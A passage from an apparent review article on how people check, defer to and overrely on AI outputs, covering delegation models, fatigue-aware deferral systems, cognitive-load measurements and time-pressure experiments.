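When checking is twice as hard, a skilled checker puts in half the effort and does barely better than by hand. The α below which workers stop checking also rises, from 0.18 to 0.36. A worker with α = 0.3 would put in an effort of 0.49 when fresh and none when tired, and their success rate would fall from 71% to 65%. Fatigue probably makes redoing the task harder too, so the last row doubles the difficulty of both checking and redoing. A worker gains less from finding an error if correcting it takes more effort.

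### Why behaviour jumps

Delegation is all-or-nothing in this model. The worker's payoff is linear in d, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is better still. A tiny difference between workers can therefore lead to opposite choices. Workers too unreliable at checking to bother with it switch to delegation when the effort of handwork lowers their payoff by more than 1.4 units, the value of the ten percentage points of success that delegation loses. Just below that threshold, a worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while a worker just above it delegates without checking and succeeds 65% of the time.

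Checking effort can also jump. A fast worker who needs only 1 unit to do the task by hand does so while α is below about 0.35. Just above that point, the worker delegates with a checking effort of 0.75, and the success rate falls from 75% to 74%. Workers who are slightly better at checking therefore succeed less often, because they now prefer delegating and checking to doing the task by hand.

Some of these jumps depend on the details of the model. For the slower worker with β = 0.5, effort rises gradually from zero once α passes 0.18. It jumps only in versions of the model where the first steps of checking take a lot of effort or find little, as when a reviewer has to open and read a long file before comparing anything. Adding a small penalty for heavy delegation also makes the switch away from manual work more gradual, since some workers then delegate only part of the time.

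The worker's best choice may not suit the employer, even without fatigue, bias or any mistake about how good the AI is. In the paper's default case, the employer gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and the worker's effort reduces the employer's payoff by only 30% as much as it reduces the worker's. For a worker with β = 0.5, the employer gets 6.75 units if the worker does the task by hand and only 4.9 if the worker delegates it to the AI without checking. The worker prefers to delegate, which yields the worker 3.1 units, compared with 2.0 for doing the task by hand.

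### Deadlines and better tools

One extension of the model gives the worker a limited budget of time or attention:

(1 − d) × C_w + d × C_v(s) ≤ 0.6

The fast worker can no longer do the task by hand, because that takes 1 unit of time. If this worker's α is 0.1, checking is not worth the effort. When the task cannot be split, the worker has to delegate it unchecked, and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. This is the best option the worker has time for, though a manager might blame the drop on laziness or misplaced trust.

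The same deadline makes little difference to the slower worker with α = 1, who was already delegating. This worker's checking effort falls from 0.68 to 0.6 and success from 80% to 79%. In this model, deadlines most harm people who would rather avoid the AI and are poor at checking it. The time budget leaves out redoing a task after finding an error, so a real deadline would probably discourage checking more.

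A better AI tool can also make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the fast worker who is poor at checking switches from doing the task by hand to delegating it without checking, and success falls from 75% to 70%. If the AI's success rate stays at 65% but the worker believes it has improved, the same switch lowers success to 65%. Success falls in both cases because the AI is less accurate than the worker; with an AI more accurate than the worker, even unchecked delegation would succeed more often than working by hand.

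Employers who can observe checking could pay for it directly. With a reward of 0.2 units for full checking effort, and less for partial effort, the slower worker would start checking at an α of 0.14 instead of 0.18. In practice, workers might do more of whatever the employer can see, such as keeping the file open, whether or not it helps them find errors.

### Whether people make this calculation

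The model describes what a worker should do, given certain goals and costs. It cannot show that people behave this way or that they know their own costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* illustrates the model with one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. To estimate how much the clinician valued success, the paper assumes that the clinician chose the best possible amount of checking. The example therefore cannot test whether the clinician did so, and the paper does not present it as a test.

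The basic model also leaves out one form of underreliance, because its workers never overrule a correct AI answer. An extension covers workers who underestimate the AI and so delegate too little. The paper excluded the 4.9% of cases in the clinician's records in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong. The timing data also fit the model awkwardly, because the clinician took longer on average with the AI than without it. The paper found that the AI saved effort only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent using the interface.

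Workers would also find it hard to learn the numbers that the model assumes they know. To estimate α, they would need to know how many errors they have missed, and many missed errors never come to light. People may also misjudge their own effort, as studies that measure mental load can show. Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes can at least test the model's prediction that people check less when checking becomes harder.

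### How AI advice changes what people find out for themselves

The cases so far involve checking a finished output, but AI advice often comes earlier, when a person can still gather more evidence. For example, a doctor may see a risk score before deciding which tests to order. Chen and colleagues model this with a perfectly rational person who pays for extra information. They judge the result by the value of the final decision, without subtracting the cost of the information, because an employer or patient usually sees the decision and not the effort behind it.

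In one of their examples, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient has a severe illness, for which treatment is worth 3 units, a 30% chance of a low-risk illness, for which it is worth 1, and a 60% chance of a condition that makes treatment harmful, for which it is worth −3. Leaving the patient untreated is worth 0. Without AI, the clinician orders tests and makes decisions worth an average of 0.364 units per patient. Subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

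An AI tool then identifies every severe case perfectly. The clinician treats those patients, for an average gain of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 units. Among the remaining patients, a third have the low-risk illness and treatment would harm the rest. Even a perfect test would gain only a third of a unit per patient in this group, which is too little to justify the effort of any test, so the clinician stops testing and leaves them all untreated. Although the AI made no mistakes, the value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

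The clinician is better off because the net value after testing costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Patients with the low-risk illness are worse off because some of them would have received treatment after a test. Whether the AI did harm therefore depends on whose interests we count, as it did with the worker and the employer.

This kind of harm requires at least three possible states of the world. Chen and colleagues prove that with two states, AI advice never lowers the average value of a rational person's decisions, provided the effort of getting information depends on how much uncertainty it removes. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a ruling is right or wrong faces two states. If the reviewer must also find out which of several things is wrong, there are more states, and advice about one of those things could lead the reviewer to stop looking for the others.

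Advice can also divert a person's attention even if they keep searching. In a second example, someone sorts cases into four categories. A correct answer is worth 30 units in each of the three important categories and 5 in the routine one. Without AI, the person looks only for signs of the important categories. When the AI suggests that a case is probably routine, the person starts to consider that category too and pays less attention to the distinctions that matter more. This lowers the value of the decisions by only about 0.6%, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

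In this model, making advice easier to understand can lead to worse decisions. If the advice is hard enough to interpret, the person ignores it and investigates independently. If it is easier to interpret, the person may rely on it and skip an investigation that would have found more. Making advice more informative can also lower decision quality before raising it, although perfect advice removes the problem because the person needs nothing else. How often real advice falls into the harmful range is unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations record which tests, searches and checks people carry out after seeing AI advice, as well as their final decisions.

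### Which cases to send to a person

An organisation can use software to choose which cases people see, instead of leaving them to decide what to check. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. In the basic version, the system passes a case to a human expert when the expert is more likely than the AI to get it right. Most such systems treat the expert's accuracy as constant, so they don't account for fatigue.

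A made-up example shows how much accuracy can be lost under that assumption. Suppose 100 cases arrive in a day, half of them hard. An expert is right on 90% of the first 50 cases they handle and 70% of the rest, while the AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. On average, the expert alone would get 80 right and the AI alone 77.5. Sending the first 50 arrivals to the expert and the rest to the AI would yield about 84, but sending the hard cases to the expert and the easy ones to the AI would yield 92.5. Each case the expert takes uses up one of the 50 they can handle before fatigue sets in, so more cases are decided correctly when those 50 are the ones the AI is worst at.

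Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to make this kind of trade-off. It counts the cases that it has already sent to the expert and takes the count into account when deciding on the next one. The simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along a curve:

accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

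Here n is the number of cases so far, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. In one of the paper's examples, peak accuracy is 100%, the lowest accuracy is 70% and k is 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, accuracy would fall to 85% at the midpoint, between cases 37 and 38, and to about 73% by case 60.

The researchers compared their system with four others on a set of everyday images, scoring each by its accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between expert and AI. When the experts barely tired, the new system scored 79.6 and the best of the others scored 78.8. The gap widened as fatigue increased, with scores of 76.9 and 73.1 under normal fatigue and 72.4 and 67.4 when the experts tired rapidly. Each system was tested on the fatigue pattern it had been trained on.

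These experts were simulated, and every case tired them equally. Deferral systems tend to send people the hardest cases, so real experts might tire sooner than the number of cases suggests. The simulated experts also could not recover during a session, so the results cannot be used to decide when to give someone a break.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, present a system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. It can also use the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it with accuracy patterns from three people who had labelled images online. Compared with a system that ignored time, it raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed those people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest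 could have been due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern. Withholding the record of recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points as long as the experts behaved as they had in training. The record mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also found clear gains when they simulated radiologists over a working week. However, they had exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of those gains does not show what a hospital could expect.

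A system that stops sending cases to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest that it occasionally send the expert a case to check. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and that human oversight shrinks whenever the AI takes over from someone it classifies as tired.

Experts can also simply run out of time. In a model by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model answers questions and can send doubtful ones to a queue of experts. The best rule is to defer when the answer's chance of being correct falls below a cut-off:

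cut-off = 1 − (cost of deferring one more question ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The penalty for deferring a question to experts includes the extra waiting it causes for later questions. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for deferring when the queue is short, the experts should see every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the penalty for deferring to 5, they should see only those below 50%. An answer that merits review when the queue is short may therefore go out unchecked when it is long. In a simulation with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could keep up, but was essential when they could not.

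The system finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the question. Early overconfidence could therefore last indefinitely, because the system would stop collecting the evidence that might correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by starting the system with pessimistic estimates of the AI's accuracy, so that it defers more until it has learned enough. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a system must learn what each person or AI is good at without exceeding anyone's long-run capacity.

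In the queue model, experts always give the right answer, however long the queue, whereas Zhang and colleagues' experts get tired but never face a backlog. Real reviewers may be tired and face a backlog at the same time, and a growing queue may make them rush. In deferral models, the expert also replaces the AI on a case and decides it independently. But a benefits officer usually receives the AI's draft along with a doubtful case, and may accept the draft without much thought.

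## Measurements of mental load during AI use

The delegation model assumes that workers know how much effort checking takes. That assumption is hard to test because nobody can observe cognitive load directly. Researchers infer it from how people rate a task, how fast they respond to a second task, how their bodies react and what they write. An AI tool can improve one of these measures while worsening another.

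### What each instrument records

The most familiar instrument is NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how well they did, how hard they had to work, and how discouraged or stressed they were. Researchers often average the answers into one score. The questionnaire is easy to administer, but the answers depend on what people remember, and one score for an hour's work can't show that ten minutes of it were especially demanding. Averaging also hides changes that cancel out. If an AI tool raises a reviewer's rating for mental demand from 3 to 5 and lowers the rating for feeling rushed from 5 to 3, the average stays the same. A high score could come from a hard case (intrinsic load) or a badly presented draft (extraneous load). *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds that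 asking people often enough to follow their load from moment to moment would disrupt the work.

In the detection-response task, widely used to study distracted driving, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds and the person presses a button. The more the main task occupies people, the longer they take to respond. The method gives at least a dozen readings a minute and does not depend on people remembering how hard the task was. However, a slow response does not show whether the person was struggling with a confusing screen or thinking productively about a hard problem. Typing also interferes with pressing the button, and responding to the signal is itself a small extra task.

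Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, and a camera can record the change continuously. But pupils respond much more strongly to light, so they shrink when a person turns from a dark code editor to a bright chat window, however hard the person is thinking. Excitement and tiredness also change pupil size. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When working memory is busy, slow rhythms called theta waves usually strengthen over the front of the head, and slightly faster alpha waves often weaken. Blinks and jaw movements interfere with the recording, and drowsiness changes the same rhythms. Neither method shows whether the load came from the task or from how it was presented. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, point out that the equipment is impractical for everyday work because it is expensive,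 hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise from the surroundings.

Software can also estimate load from a chat transcript, for example by measuring how far each reply strays from the question. This needs no equipment and interrupts nobody, so it can cover thousands of conversations. However, the software analyzes only the text, so a rambling reply gets the same score whether the user studies every line or skips to the last paragraph.

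### Slower reactions and unchanged ratings

White and colleagues combined the vibrating motor with NASA-TLX in a study of 20 computer science students at Colorado State University. Each student read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long, and could consult Google's Gemini on a second screen for three of them. Because every student worked both with and without AI (a within-subject design), differences between quick and slow students could not explain the result. After each reading, the student answered four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible but without AI, then rated the workload.

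Students took 11.2% longer overall to press the button in the AI condition. The gap was 12.7% during the reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when nobody had access to the AI. Yet the students' ratings of workload and task difficulty did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

Only students with AI had to type, which might have slowed their button presses. The researchers therefore removed all responses from typing periods, 2.6% of the total. Keeping them would have raised the estimated slowdown to 13.5%. Nobody typed during the quiz, so typing cannot explain the gap there.

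The researchers suggest that the AI added to the students' work, because they had to write prompts, read replies and compare the replies with the code, as well as understand the code itself. This extra work was over by the time of the quiz, so the slower reactions there need another explanation. White and colleagues think that students who had used the AI understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

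The study included only 20 students from one university, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group. The finding that workload ratings did not change is less certain than the slowdown. Each student gave six ratings but an average of about 400 usable button presses, so the study could have missed a modest change in how hard the work felt. The students also gave their ratings after a quiz that they always took without AI, so each rating covered both the reading and the quiz. Asking them right after the reading would have better tested whether they noticed the extra load.

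The quiz results don't show whether the extra load did any good. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, and about half of all attempts earned full marks. With scores so close to the maximum, the quiz could not have shown much benefit from the AI. Some of the load may have come from the effort of reviewing properly, since students reported checking the AI's explanations against the code when the code was complex. But roughly a quarter of the students said they mostly read the AI's explanation instead of the code.

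### Clinicians who found their work less demanding

Some workers rate their work as easier with AI. For *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 131 clinicians who carry out first assessments for talking therapies in England's National Health Service. Some of their patients had first answered questions from a chatbot, Limbic Access, which gives the clinician a report on the patient's symptom scores, level of risk and likely problems. Other patients had come through a family doctor, a phone call or another route, usually with less information.

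On a shortened NASA-TLX with a scale from 0 to 6, the clinicians rated their workload at 3.5 for assessments with the AI report and 3.9 for those without it. They reported less mental demand and less hurry with the report, but no significant difference in how hard they had to work. They also found it easier to prepare and to finish within the appointment.

This may be consistent with the result from the students. The clinicians received a finished report before the appointment, while the students had to work with a chatbot and code at the same time. An AI tool could lower load by organising information in advance and raise it by requiring attention during the task.

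The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment. Clinicians were recalling the previous 30 days, and they answered all the questions about AI-supported assessments before those about other assessments. The study did not randomly assign patients to the chatbot, so its users may have been younger or had simpler problems. The comparison also does not separate the effect of AI from that of having more information, so a good standard form might have helped as much. The study did not objectively measure the clinicians' load or accuracy, and some authors work for Limbic, which makes the tool.

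### Expected and actual savings

Two studies from May 2026 tested whether people can predict how much time and effort AI will save them. The first, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 836 people to do short tasks either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The 24 tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, finding a spelling mistake and summarising an article. A sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take.

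People predicting AI's effect expected it to save 68.5 seconds per task. It made no significant difference to the average time, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It also made the work feel easier, lowering the average NASA-TLX workload rating by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer. They spent much of that time trying to understand the chatbot's long answers.

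The same team reported three further studies, with 2,691 people in total, in Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *The efficiency-gain illusion*. One of them repeated the comparison with 600 people making predictions and 1,001 doing the tasks:

| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
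| Effort without AI (seven-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (seven-point scale) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted fairly well how long tasks would take them alone, but they expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they actually did. They correctly predicted the effort of working with AI but expected working alone to be harder than it was. The time saving was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took longer on average than dealing with the answer, even though people copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions.

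In the other two studies, people could choose whether to use AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not (an average of 2.11 versus 1.99 in one study). This is possibly because people turn to AI when they find a task hard, so they would have reported more effort anyway. Random assignment removes this difference between users and non-users, so the 0.62-point fall is better evidence of how AI affects the effort people feel.

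People also misjudged their own habits. When asked in advance, one sample preferred AI for 33% of tasks, but people who did the tasks used it for 47%. Some even used it to add 27 and 56. Practice did not correct the misjudgment. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among those who had done the first two alone. Those who had to use AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

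These findings come from one team using nearly the same tasks and design throughout, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. The tasks took under five minutes and had little at stake, so AI may save much more time on longer work. The comparisons of predicted and actual savings left out wrong and careless answers, so they do not show whether people who felt less effort missed more errors.

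These studies also measured effort with ratings. Their participants gave lower ratings with AI, while White and colleagues' students gave similar ratings with and without it. The tasks may explain the difference. A chatbot can write a thank-you note or correct a spelling mistake for someone, but the students had to understand the code themselves because a quiz followed. Reviewers are more like the students because they still have to understand the draft the AI has written.

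### Load estimated from what people and AI write

Lepine and colleagues studied a much longer task, in which 34 finance and accounting professionals had up to 10 hours to estimate the value of a fictional tyre manufacturer. They could use GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Experienced valuers then graded the reports on 101 subtasks, such as setting a discount rate. The main analysis covers 1,178 observations from 33 of the 34 participants, each linking one person's conversations about a subtask to their grade for it.

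The researchers estimated each subtask's intrinsic load by scoring it on seven features, including how much judgement it required and how much its parts depended on one another, and adding up the scores. Experts rated some of the subtasks, and AI helped extend the ratings to the rest.

The estimate of extraneous load was higher when the AI's replies matched the user's requests less closely. The researchers first labelled by hand which subtasks each message discussed. Software then converted the text into lists of numbers representing its meaning and compared each prompt with the reply. A reply scored well if it dealt with the subtasks the user had raised and anything it added was connected to them. The software also used a map of financial concepts, because two passages can share a vocabulary without serving the same purpose. For example, a reply about choosing similar companies for comparison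 is about valuation but does not help someone who asked how to project cash flows.

When extraneous load was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between observations, grades were about 0.47 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. For intrinsic load, the difference was about 0.15 points, about a third as large. Reports that used more of the AI's text received better grades. People also used more of its text when extraneous load was high, which offset only part of the lower quality.

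Task switching in the AI's replies was the strongest predictor of lower quality among the specific problems studied. It happened mainly when the model brought up subtasks the user had not asked about. Once the analysis controlled for switching, neither too much loosely related information nor failure to answer part of a request predicted lower quality. Users who raised several closely related subtasks together tended to get higher grades, so complexity may do less harm when the user introduces it.

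Extraneous load was more strongly associated with poor work among less experienced professionals, at 0.61 points compared with a statistically uncertain 0.22 for the others. This fits the idea in Cognitive Load Theory that experts can use schemas to make sense of badly organised material. Disorganised conversations also tended to stay disorganised, with users often following one confusing prompt with another, whatever the AI wrote in between.

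All these estimates are proxies because they measure features of the text and assume that those features load the reader's working memory. Lepine and colleagues tried 86 settings of their software, and higher estimated extraneous load went with lower quality in all of them. The result therefore does not depend on any one setting, but every setting relies on the same assumption about working memory. The researchers did not compare their estimates with workload ratings, reaction times or physiological signals. An off-topic reply could also have made a report worse without overloading the user, by leading them to spend time on the wrong subtask.

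The threefold difference is also uncertain because random error in a measure usually weakens its association with other variables. Intrinsic load may look less important partly because the ratings measured it less accurately.

Even a perfect measure of load would not show that extraneous load caused the poor work, because nobody randomly assigned participants to clear or confusing conversations. A participant's poor understanding of discount rates might have led to a vague prompt, a wandering reply and a poor analysis, without the reply doing any harm. In the same analysis, participants with more years of experience received lower grades, by about half a point per standard deviation after allowing for seniority, but few people would conclude that experience makes analysts worse at their jobs. To find out whether task switching does harm, researchers could randomly give some analysts an assistant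 that keeps to the requested subtask and others one that raises new subtasks.

### Signs of difficulty in everyday conversations

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, September 2026) used a simpler text-based method to find moments when users visibly got stuck. The study analysed more than 84,000 conversations about finance or health that ChatGPT and Gemini users had agreed to share. It looked for users who repeated an earlier request in similar words and users who asked the AI to clarify a confusing answer.

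The relationship of length and reading difficulty to these signs of trouble varied. In finance, long answers were associated with more requests for clarification when they were dense with information and fewer when they were not. In finance and health, a varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but this association weakened as answers got longer. Asking an AI tool to be brief may therefore help with some answers but remove useful explanation from others.

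The odds of a clarification request also varied with the user's purpose. They were about 2.6 times as high in conversations where people wanted to learn about finance as in those where they did not, and about a quarter lower where people wanted a simple fact. Someone who wants to learn has to connect several unfamiliar ideas, which would count as higher intrinsic load under Cognitive Load Theory.

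Some of the results about length may come from how Wang and colleagues measured it. They averaged all the answers in conversations without a repeated request, but only the answers before the first repeat in conversations with one. If answers tend to grow as a conversation continues, this alone would make long answers appear to go with fewer problems. Like Lepine and colleagues, they did not assign answers at random. Gemini users had about four times the odds of repeating a request, but they may have differed from ChatGPT users in ways the researchers could not measure.

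Repeated requests and questions are also imperfect signs of difficulty. People may repeat a request because the answer was wrong or because they want another version. Others may be confused but give up without asking. Someone who misunderstands an answer without realising it has no reason to ask about it, and a reviewer who does this might confidently approve a bad draft.

### When ratings and behaviour agree

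People can usually tell when a task gets harder. *The efficiency-gain illusion* used 12 types of task, each with an easier and a harder version. People rated the harder version as more effortful in all 12 cases and took longer over it in 11. Ratings and behaviour seem to agree best when the task changes but people do it the same way.

Measures of mental load agree less well when people start using an AI tool, which replaces some of the work with writing prompts, waiting and reading answers. In the earlier study by Yu and colleagues, time and rated effort had a correlation of only 0.26, so differences in one accounted for about 7% of the differences in the other. The ratings may still be accurate, because waiting for an answer takes time but little thought. White and colleagues found a mismatch between reaction times and workload ratings that is harder to dismiss, since both are supposed to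 reflect mental load. They cite a 1988 paper on similar mismatches, so the problem predates current AI tools.

Reviewers often have to rely on how hard the work feels when they decide whether to take another case, pass it to a colleague or stop for the day. A benefits officer may find well-written AI drafts as easy to read at 4 p.m. as at 10 a.m., even if the officer has become worse at spotting errors. The officer might then assume the afternoon's checking is just as careful and keep working when a break or a second opinion would be safer.

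None of these studies measured load while people checked AI drafts for known errors, so nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss for this reason. Ratings of mental load rise with difficulty, so a reviewer who feels overloaded should probably take the feeling seriously, but feeling fine is weaker evidence that a reviewer is fit to review. An employer could check a reviewer's fitness by occasionally including a case with a known error and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

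## Experiments with time pressure and competing tasks

Researchers can directly test whether time pressure or distraction changes which AI outputs a reviewer accepts by giving people less time or a second task and counting how often they follow correct and incorrect advice. Workload ratings cannot show whether such a change occurs.

### More reliance and worse reliance

People who rely on AI more under pressure do not necessarily make worse decisions. Suppose a benefits officer answers yes-or-no questions with an AI system's answers on the screen. With plenty of time, the officer follows 85% of the system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In a hurry, the officer follows 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The officer's accuracy is:

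accuracy = AI accuracy × share of right answers followed + (1 − AI accuracy) × share of wrong answers rejected

| AI accuracy | Officer's accuracy with plenty of time | Officer's accuracy in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 60% | 75% | 69% |

In these invented figures, overreliance rises from 40% to 70% in every row, but it lowers accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The example shows why an experiment on time pressure needs to measure accuracy as well as reliance, and why its result depends on how often the researchers set the AI to be wrong.

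### Advice before or after one's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules produced an intermediate symptom that participants had to work out before going further. Two medicines worked, and the better one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for any other. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

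Some participants got no advice, some saw it with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. A mixed group got one of these three treatments at random for each puzzle. To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole shift. The other counted down 60 seconds for each alien, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but participants could still answer late.

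In the larger experiment, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with the clocks or without them:

| Advice | Clocks | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Faulty advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| Before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
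| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | No | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| Mixed | Yes | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

People who saw the advice first accepted faulty advice much more often under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. Yet their average score fell by only 0.03 points per puzzle, while the score of people without advice fell by 0.15. The advice therefore raised scores more under time pressure (by 0.23 points) than without time pressure (by 0.11), even though people used it less critically.

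They also worked almost twice as fast. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens and accept about three faulty recommendations in an unhurried shift, compared with 29 aliens and seven faulty recommendations in a hurried one. A clinic with a long queue might accept more errors in order to treat more patients if the typical error were a second-best medicine, but not if it were a dangerous medicine.

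"Faulty advice" here includes recommendations of the second-best medicine, so the measure covers more than overreliance on wrong answers. It also counts every match between a participant's final answer and the AI's, including answers the participant reached independently.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51% of faulty advice without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores were 0.74 and 0.72, respectively.

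Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had already worked a shift under time pressure kept much the same pace and habits when the clocks were removed. This would have hidden part of the effect, so they gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment. They suggest that people learn a quick way to do the task and keep using it. Practice may also have made everyone faster. If the carry-over is real, reviewers who rush through a backlog on Monday may still check hastily on Tuesday, though the researchers did not follow participants beyond a single session.

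People who accepted a lot of faulty advice in the first ten minutes of the larger experiment tended to do so in the last ten. When the researchers split participants in half by how much faulty advice they accepted, the more sceptical half outscored both the AI and the people who had no advice, while the other half did not outscore both. Most of this pattern held when the researchers classified people by the first half of the shift and scored them on the second. Standard personality questions did little to predict who would rely too much on the AI.

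### Anchoring under a time limit

One explanation for why people rely too much on AI when rushed is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. On this account, people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it as they consider the evidence. Adjusting takes time and effort, so they stop once they reach a plausible answer.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as an extra weight on the AI's answer. For example, a person predicting whether a student will pass a course might have evidence that favours "fail" by 3 to 1, while the AI says "pass" and its past record makes that worth 2 to 1 the other way. With no other information, the odds of "fail" are:

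odds of "fail" = 3 × (1/2)^β

When β is 1, the person gives the AI's answer its proper weight, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of "fail". When β is 2, the odds of "fail" drop to 0.75 to 1, so the person accepts the AI's answer.

The researchers tested how time limits affected 47 people's predictions of whether real students had passed. Participants first trained on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more cases, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The size of the gain is uncertain and could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

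Participants rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, no matter how much time they had. The AI was right in 58.3% of the 36 cases, which implies that about seven of those other predictions were also wrong. More time apparently helped people mainly with errors they knew enough to recognise.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether an organisation could use this result. One group got 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Two other groups got the same average time, distributed evenly in one and at random in the other. Overall accuracy was about 61% in all three groups, and 61.9% among people who worked without AI. Varying the time by confidence may have backfired slightly, because the first group also agreed less often with the AI's confident predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the pattern of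 long and short limits made the AI seem worse than it was.

In the same experiment, time alone did not stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. With the same 25 seconds, people who could see the AI's answer were right 37.5% of the time, or 43.8% if they also saw its confidence.

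These participants were novices, but anchoring also appears among specialists. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as:

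reliance = distance moved from first estimate ÷ (distance moved + remaining distance from the AI's estimate)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then changed their answer to 30% would have a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

Without the countdown, the experts' average error was 11.7 percentage points with AI and 13.6 when they worked alone. With the countdown, it was 12.2 with AI and 15.3 alone. In this experiment, experts relied more on the AI when hurried and were still more accurate than hurried experts without it.

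The countdown did not change how often experts followed the AI into a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for a genetic test, then moved to the wrong side along with the AI. There were 19 such cases in 280 judgements both with and without the countdown. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference might not be real. If it is, time pressure makes harmful reliance on the AI more damaging but not more common. Experts' judgements also vary from day to day, so some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second look without any AI.

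### Which part of the decision is rushed

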